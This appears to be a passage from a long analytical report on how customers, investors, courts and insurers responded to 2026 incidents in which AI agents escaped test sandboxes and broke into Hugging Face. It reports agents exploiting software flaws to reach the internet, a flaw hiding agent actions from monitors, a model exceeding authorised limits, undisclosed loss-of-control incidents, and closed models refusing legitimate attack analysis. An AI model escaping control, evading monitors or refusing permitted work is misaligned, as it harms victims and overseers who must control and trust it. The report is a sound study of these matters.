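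### Customers kept buying

The two companies' sales grew quickly after the break-ins.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, as a yearly rate | Over $20 billion (2025) | Over $40 billion (reported in August); nearly $70 billion (reported in late September from unnamed sources) |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | About 900 million (February) | 1.2 billion (late September) |
| Anthropic's revenue in three months | $11.5 billion (April to June) | $17.0 billion (July to September) |

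Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because they come from a filing with the financial regulator. OpenAI's last figure is doubtful because it would mean that sales rose by about 75% in under seven weeks, so the two reports may not have measured the same thing. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, by Ramp, a company that handles payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, reports almost no growth in its customers' spending on AI models in August and September.

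Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by about 140% in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's products. Users disliked several of the company's models that summer, and OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, impressed them. The slowdown may therefore not have been a reaction by customers to the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July.

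Falling prices also held back revenue without reducing use. In October, Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI, while the average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21%, according to Inc. Russia (2026). These figures imply that customers processed about 29% more text.

### Why rising sales do not prove indifference

Sales totals cannot show what customers would have done without the break-ins. Suppose OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of 70 billion dollars but would have reached 75 billion if the break-ins had not worried some customers. The company would have lost 5 billion dollars a year, more than enough to pay for much stricter testing, but anyone looking at the totals would see only rapid growth.

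Researchers would normally look for such a loss by comparing OpenAI with a competitor that had no incident. That comparison fails because Anthropic, the most obvious alternative, disclosed its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI did. Customers who objected to what happened to Hugging Face could not avoid the problem by switching from ChatGPT to Claude, the way shoppers worried about the ozone layer in 1975 could switch from aerosol to roll-on deodorant.

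Some customers may also have cared about safety but had no reason to leave. The agents broke out during internal tests with safeguards off, which is little evidence of how safe a finished product will be for the company that buys it. Others may have believed OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the fault.

The largest customers could have privately demanded better safeguards without this showing up in the figures. About 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data, roughly 850 companies, provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from that group. Many are technology and finance firms with their own security experts. Such demands might well have worked, because businesses have told Ramp that buyers have more bargaining power than either developer in contract talks.

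Many companies also pay for several models, so a firm that moved half its work from OpenAI to Anthropic would still count as a customer of both. Even so, the data show no sign of a large loss of customers, and a customer response too small to see would give a developer little reason to slow down.

### What investors paid

Investors showed little fear either. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its March funding round, and in late September Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in November at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand allowed it to sell 980 million at $83.

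That price valued Anthropic at about 1.5 trillion dollars, counting employees' stock options, down from the 2 trillion people had been discussing in early October. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes the gap to a general slide in AI shares, as investors questioned whether heavy spending on the technology would pay off. The lower valuation therefore may not have been a penalty for danger. The shares opened high enough on the first morning of trading to close the gap.

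Nobody seems to have published an event study of the break-ins. Such a study compares a company's share price with the rest of the market around the day news breaks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July, so researchers would have to study the listed companies that own parts of them, where any effect would be hard to detect. If the news cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion, a listed company worth $3 trillion that owned a quarter of OpenAI would lose about $21 billion, or 0.7% of its own value. Shares in large technology companies often move by more than that on an ordinary day.

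Anthropic's prospectus, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, shows which dangers the company expected to cost it money. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document. Anthropic acknowledged that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that customers and governments might turn against the whole industry after a serious incident at any developer. This situation would resemble Baland and Ferroni's market, where buyers cannot tell firms apart.

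Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not all insurers together, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A similar shortage of insurance delayed reactor construction in the 1950s, but investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. This may be partly because a company with a reactor risked losing a large existing business, while Anthropic's shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares.

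The chance that AI kills everyone may not affect an AI company's share price. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain has no financial reason to count it, because both investments would be worthless if it happened. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, much as it does in Tan's model of racing states. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them.

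Shareholders who wanted more caution could not force it by vote, because Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust chooses four of the seven directors. The same arrangement stops shareholders from forcing the company to move faster.

### Pressure from rivals

Competition had weakened one safety promise months before the break-ins. Since 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

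Gan's model gives that argument some support, since one company out of three acting alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But the argument also lets a company keep going however dangerous its models become, as long as a competitor is close behind. With several developers this close together, the condition for pausing might never be met.

Pressure to release models on time may have contributed directly to the attack on Hugging Face. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The account comes from anonymous workers. If it is right,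 OpenAI knew enough to prevent the break-in but set the warning aside to meet a release date.

There is little sign that a safer rival profited from OpenAI's embarrassment. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety. In September, the month OpenAI released Astra, the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points to 40.6%, while the share paying Anthropic rose by only 0.25 points to 43.8%. In October OpenAI's share did not move and Anthropic's rose to 44.8%. By then OpenAI had paused training and Anthropic had published its essay on slowing down, but monthly changes of a point or less are too small to show that customers rewarded caution.

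Strict safeguards even lost their makers some work, because they gave Hugging Face, the victim of one developer's carelessness, a good reason to choose a product with fewer restrictions. When the company tried to analyse the attack, the closed models it normally used refused because their safety limits ruled out discussing how such attacks work. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said it tried several models before turning to an open one, which it could adapt and run on its own machines, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

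### The pauses and the shelved model

Developers held back several times in 2026. The table lists the reasons developers gave or news organisations reported, and who would have suffered most of the harm.

| What the company did | Reason | Who was in danger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (August) | Its models had escaped from a test | Mainly outsiders |
| Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and riskier training for several weeks (August) | To improve security and control of its models | Mainly outsiders |
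| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model had gained limited internet access | Mainly outsiders |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Customers and outsiders |
| Anthropic agreed to admit independent evaluators (September) | Safety research needed time to catch up | Everyone |

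Only OpenAI's shelved model fits the claim that unsafe AI will not sell. A business that asks an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to open the payroll too. OpenAI could have expected complaints and cancelled contracts, which gave it a commercial reason to shelve the model. However, the Wall Street Journal's report on the decision, as Reuters relayed it, was about safety tests rather than sales.

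In the other cases customers had little at stake, and OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT and its other products as normal while training stopped. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, told MIT Technology Review that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot" and fall far behind. That suggests a limit on how long any pause could last.

The September pause was short but seems to have had practical effects. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network security before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's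 actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched this too, but the two groups had not checked the fix.

Fear of bad publicity can explain part of this restraint. The August pause came a month after the attack became world news. But going by the 11 days, the September pause began on 20 September, about five days before OpenAI told the public what had happened. OpenAI may have been alarmed, or it may have expected the news to come out and wanted to be able to say that it had already stopped. Federal and Californian investigators were also interested in the company by then.

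Fear of the technology itself is most plausible in Amodei's case. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He named the Hugging Face attack as one of two developments that had convinced him. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, industry agreement on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

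Two months later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in each system's safety, whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is hard to reconcile with the February policy, or with the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as ruling out slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too.

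Anthropic would not soon have to break the promise for lack of money. It had 131.8 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about 79 billion from the share sale, which together is three times the 69.8 billion it owes over the following year for computing power and other purchases. But its commitments total about 895 billion dollars, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it can pay them only if its sales keep growing. A short pause would therefore cost it far less than a long one that let competitors take its customers.

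Some observers doubt that the calls for restraint were sincere. AI Central argues that audits and resident evaluators suit large companies, which can afford the staff, while developers who publish their models for anyone to run have no single office where an evaluator could sit. It also objects that none of the proposals dealt with the sandboxes that had failed. OpenAI did rebuild its sandboxes, but it decided how and when.

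### Lawsuits and disclosure

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had put growth ahead of safety and misled the public, and that the break-in was only one of 80 known incidents, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Bonta asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from practices he called risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

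The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which it earns in a few minutes. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled, say, 10 million Californian users and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $25 billion. The suit came four months after the attack, so it cannot have caused the summer's pauses, though OpenAI may have expected a suit like it.

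A large penalty could also discourage companies from admitting to incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company 10 million dollars in lost business and legal fees, and outsiders would otherwise discover one incident in five. Hiding an incident is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for doing so is more than 50 million dollars. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes the business professor Chris Parker, who compares disclosure to product recalls, where companies sometimes discover defects that customers and regulators cannot see. On that model, firms need a reason to come forward and should face consequences if they do not act.

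### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He later put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

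In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't remove the reward for hurrying, but all six companies would carry a similar burden under it, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to acting alone. The American nuclear operators who inspected one another also had a regulator that could shut a plant and an insurer that used the inspectors' grades. An AI company that fails its audit under the Accord faces neither. The boiler inspectors of 1838 were also paid by the owners they inspected, so much will depend on who chooses the auditor and who can read the results.

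## Liability and insurance for AI, 2023 to 2026

A court can make a company pay the people it has harmed, which an auditor who finds fault with the company under the Accord cannot do. By October 2026, people who agreed on little else about AI wanted courts to use this power. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* names Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia; David Sacks, a White House adviser; and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Sacks went further and told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which quotes him, replies that big technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to bear part of their costs. Whether Sacks is right depends on which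 harms a victim can actually get a developer to pay for.

### How a claim runs now

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system would usually sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused their loss. According to DT Next's *Product liability*, companies are generally liable if they knew or should have known about the danger.

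Hugging Face would have a fairly good claim against OpenAI. It is a single company, it knows whose agents broke in, and it can add up what the attack cost. The claim would be stronger if OpenAI's executives did ignore a warning that nobody was properly monitoring the tests. Legal experts told The Indian Express that liability is clearest where executives understood the risk. Hugging Face could also sue under the federal law against hacking, but that law covers only intentional break-ins. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that this leaves a loophole, because the company can say it had no idea its program would break in.

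AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame.

People injured by a product they use can also sue over a defect in its design. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been talking to. Courts have often been unsure whether software is a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

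Many small losses can lead to a large payout if the law helps victims sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law sets a minimum award for each work, and the authors could sue as a group. Most victims of AI would have neither advantage. If an AI agent disabled a payment network for a day and 2 million shops lost $200 each, the losses would total $400 million, but no shop would hire a lawyer to recover $200. Even a joint lawsuit might fail, because many American courts refuse damages for purely financial losses to people who had no contract with the defendant.

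Other victims cannot show whose system hurt them. A fraudster who imitates a voice with a freely available model leaves little trace of which model he used. If the victim finds out, the developer can blame the fraudster. A pending case will test that defence. The widow of a man shot dead at Florida State University claims that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

As with reactors, liability only partly deters the largest harms, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth. A firm worth $800 billion that does $5 trillion of harm takes only about a sixth of that harm into account.

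California's 2025 frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, let the state fine developers that break safety and reporting rules, but they give victims no new right to sue. In October 2026 the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any incidents involving rogue agents and help the affected organisations repair the damage. This makes developers bear some of the cost, though helping with repairs is not the same as paying damages.

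### Strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for any harm that still occurs. Suppose a new model is worth $60 million to its developer but, even with proper care, has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off without the release. A careful developer would still release the model under a negligence rule, because it would not have to pay for that harm. Strict liability would lead it to hold the model back, since it would expect to pay $100 million in damages.

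American courts already apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category, since developers themselves describe its safeguards as imperfect. Judges and juries would then not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree. Porcaro suggests that a victim might be able to collect full damages from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Aviation provides a precedent, as lawmakers imposed strict liability in the early days of flight, according to the law professor Bryan Choi, cited in DT Next.

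In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Fortune's AI editor Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must still show whose system did the harm, and the developer must be able to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and people with claims against a bankrupt company often collect only part of what it owes them.

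Open-source developers would be badly exposed to liability because they cannot control or recall a model once people have downloaded it. A university that gave away a model could owe damages for what a stranger did with it, despite earning nothing from it. Some supporters of the rule would count this exposure as a benefit, since a published model is harder to control.

A developer that is liable for whatever a hospital's software does with its model may prefer to run that software itself. This would give the developer more control over the risk but leave fewer independent companies.

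Legislators have proposed less sweeping changes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. The European Union has gone further by extending strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, and the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not a company's lost sales.

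### Paying for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to charge a developer for a catastrophe before it happens. Afterwards, the developer could not pay, and there might be no court left to sue in. But the same carelessness may first cause smaller accidents, which the developer can pay for. Weil would have courts add punitive damages in those cases, large enough to cover the disaster that could have happened.

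Suppose one type of careless release leads to a $1 million accident one time in ten, and to a $10 trillion disaster one time in 100,000. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million per release. To charge developers that amount through the accidents alone, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to each one. A careless release would then cost a developer about $100 million on average, instead of the $100,000 it would cost if the developer paid only for the accident. No other proposal makes a company bear the expected cost of a disaster it could never pay for.

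The $1 billion depends entirely on the one in 100,000, a figure nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in 10 million, the right addition is only $10 million. American law is also an obstacle, because courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. The award in this example is a thousand times the loss. Awards this large would also give developers a strong reason to hide accidents, which OpenAI's 80 incidents suggest is already a problem. Under this method, developers would pay nothing for the risk of a kind of disaster that smaller accidents don't precede.

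### What insurers cover and exclude

Few AI developers considered rogue agents when they bought insurance. They hold the same policies as other technology firms, which cover professional mistakes, injuries and property damage, and data breaches. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurance brokers expect these policies to pay for most AI harms seen so far, such as false answers and copied text. Few policies mention AI, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour.

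Insurers have begun to clarify how their policies treat AI. In November 2025 the press reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers worry more about one faulty model causing thousands of losses on the same day than about a single loss.

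Insurance policies already excluded most catastrophes. According to Trout, they almost always rule out acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. OpenAI's revenue, as reported a year later, was more than $300 million every two days.

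Start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and established firms such as Chubb and Munich Re, sell new policies made for AI. These policies cover small and medium accidents that hurt customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not pay for his article. The start-ups gain when businesses worry about gaps in their old policies, and an insurer that excludes AI from one policy can charge for covering it in another, so neither group's warnings are good evidence of how large the danger is.

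The exclusions could still put pressure on developers. A bank that cannot insure against its chatbot's mistakes may refuse to buy the chatbot unless the developer promises to pay for any resulting losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) note in *AI Governance through Markets* that some AI suppliers have offered to cover such losses without limit to keep their sales up. But these promises protect the bank, which has no reason to negotiate on behalf of people outside the contract.

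### When insurance makes firms more careful

An insured firm has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has a reason to reduce accidents, as Hartford did by inspecting boilers. Trout set out to explain when the second effect is stronger, starting with how the firm would have behaved without insurance. The firm in the table has a 2% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, which it could pay for. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that risk.

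| The firm's position | What it expects to save by taking the precaution | Does it take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and judges the risk correctly | $100 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, and thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is | $10 million | No |
| Insured at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Insured at a premium that falls if the insurer sees the precaution | $100 million | Yes |

Insurance cannot improve the first firm's conduct and may make it worse. It can improve the second firm's conduct, but only if the insurer can see what the firm is doing. The second firm won't buy the policy by choice, because a fair premium is $200 million a year and the firm believes its risk is worth only $20 million. This is Trout's main argument for making insurance compulsory.

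Overconfidence is one of several reasons a firm may take too little care. Safety research costs the same however much a firm sells, and rivals can copy it. Managers stay in their jobs for only a few years, so a disaster is likely to happen after they leave. A firm may also expect the government to rescue it. These problems are smallest for accidents that are frequent or hurt customers, because a firm soon learns about those and loses sales over them. Insurance is therefore most useful for rare disasters that hurt outsiders.

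The evidence Trout collects broadly fits this. Insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from underground fuel tanks, but studies of routine pollution found a small improvement at best, and some found that insurance made firms less careful. American car insurers made other companies' products safer by paying for crash tests and lobbying for compulsory airbags. Yet one study found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but they were already safer than average.

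Insurers can also lower their costs without lowering the harm. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach out of court. Strict liability leaves less room for this, because a firm can't avoid liability by hiding evidence that it was careless. Insurers also do poorly when claims arrive decades later, as with asbestos, since by then the careless firm may no longer exist. And when a risk is new, competing insurers often sell small, cheap policies and use the claims that follow to work out what to charge, a method that doesn't work for catastrophes.

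Insurers work hardest when a single large policy could cause them a severe loss. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, do best. His leading example is the mutual that insures American nuclear plants.

He concludes that insurance could do a great deal of good in frontier AI but won't if left to the market. He wants a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single mutual that they jointly own and that also pays for safety research. A developer could not comply by setting up its own insurer that covered nobody else. He thinks a broad mandate covering everyday accidents would be worse, because private insurers already sell that cover and the developers have good reasons to prevent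 those accidents anyway.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the main problem. He estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google or Microsoft could pay that much without insurance, but he thought it might bankrupt Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so a $20 billion bill would probably no longer bankrupt it.

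The $20 billion is also the plan's weakest point, because an insurer that can lose at most $20 billion has little financial reason to distinguish between a $20 billion disaster and a $5 trillion one. Trout hopes that precautions against the smaller disaster will also help prevent the larger. This is plausible if both would come from an agent escaping its developer's control, but not if the larger one would come from something nobody has thought of. Insurers did not foresee the September 11 attacks in 2001 or the COVID-19 lockdowns in 2020, though Trout replies that governments did not either. Insurers may also be unable to tell which developer deserves the lower premium, because nobody can yet inspect an AI model the way Hartford's inspectors could measure a boiler plate and know that it was too thin.

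### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes spreading the cost of a disaster among developers after it happens, rather than in advance as Trout's mutual would. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

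If a firm worth $800 billion did $5 trillion of harm, it would leave $4.2 trillion unpaid, and under the plan a rival with a 10% share would owe $420 billion of that. An inspection that cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in 1,000 would be worth $420 million a year to that rival alone. The strongest argument for the plan is that developers know far more than any regulator about what can go wrong in one another's laboratories. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and set up mutual insurance, and he would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary.

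One objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money. The developer therefore loses as much as it would today, and its competitors, rather than its victims, bear the remaining loss. Competitors who suspect a developer of recklessness then have more reason to watch it.

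Another problem is that the proposed formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its carelessness, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. Reactor owners have been under a similar rule since the 1970s, and Trout notes that they did not start policing one another until Three Mile Island, although their shares were small then. AI companies compete much more directly than those owners did, so they would be reluctant to let in each other's engineers. A disaster could also easily cost more than the whole industry has. A rival worth $200 billion cannot pay $420 billion, so it would consider only the $200 billion it could lose.

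### Bonds that pay victims

Investors could take on part of the risk instead. A developer that issued an AI risk bond would borrow money from them and leave it with a trustee. If a harm defined in advance occurred, the trustee would use the money to compensate the victims. If not, the investors would get it back with interest. Insurers have sold similar bonds to cover hurricane losses since the 1990s.

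The bond's interest rate would show the public how risky investors think each developer is. If safe loans pay 4% and investors see a 2% chance of losing everything in a year, they need about 6.1% interest. If they see a 5% chance, they need about 9.5%. On a $100 million bond, the developer they consider riskier would pay about $3.4 million more a year. Victims could also get their money within weeks, without a lawsuit.

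Under the proposal, however, each developer would write its own definition of the harm. Supporters expect investors to demand more interest if the definition is too narrow or too lenient. But investors lose money only when the bond pays out, so they seem more likely to accept less interest for such a definition, even though a bond that almost never pays out is useless to victims. The conditions on the World Bank's pandemic bonds caused a related problem, delaying about $196 million in COVID-19 payments to poorer countries until the disease had spread around the world. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed millions of computers, as another warning that a bond's trigger may not match people's losses.

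### Insurers, auditors, buyers and investors together

Tomei and colleagues make a broader case for governing AI through markets. Besides insurance, they rely on outside audits, on large customers that set conditions before they buy, and on investors who examine a company's risks before they put money in. Their starting point is that many businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot judge what might go wrong. They express the value of an uncertain project as

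RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the buyer's average expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI system to earn it $100 million, with σ at $80 million and λ at 0.5. The system is then worth $60 million to the bank. If a trusted audit cuts σ to $40 million, the value rises to $80 million, and the developer can charge up to $20 million more. Developers would have a commercial reason to let auditors in, so governments would not have to force them.

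This incentive does not extend to harm suffered by people who are not the bank's customers. If the system does them $40 million of harm, the bank's figure in the formula stays at $80 million. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out such costs unless somebody adds them, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They want governments to standardise what developers disclose, so that insurers and investors can compare one developer with another. They also concede that insurers cannot see inside most models, and that one fault in a widely used model could spread through many industries at once.

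Their example of insurance changing behaviour is that commercial property owners in areas prone to natural disasters put on new roofs to get a better rate as premiums rose. Those owners were protecting their own buildings. An insurer will charge an AI developer for the risk of damage to other people's property only if a law or contract makes the developer pay for that damage.
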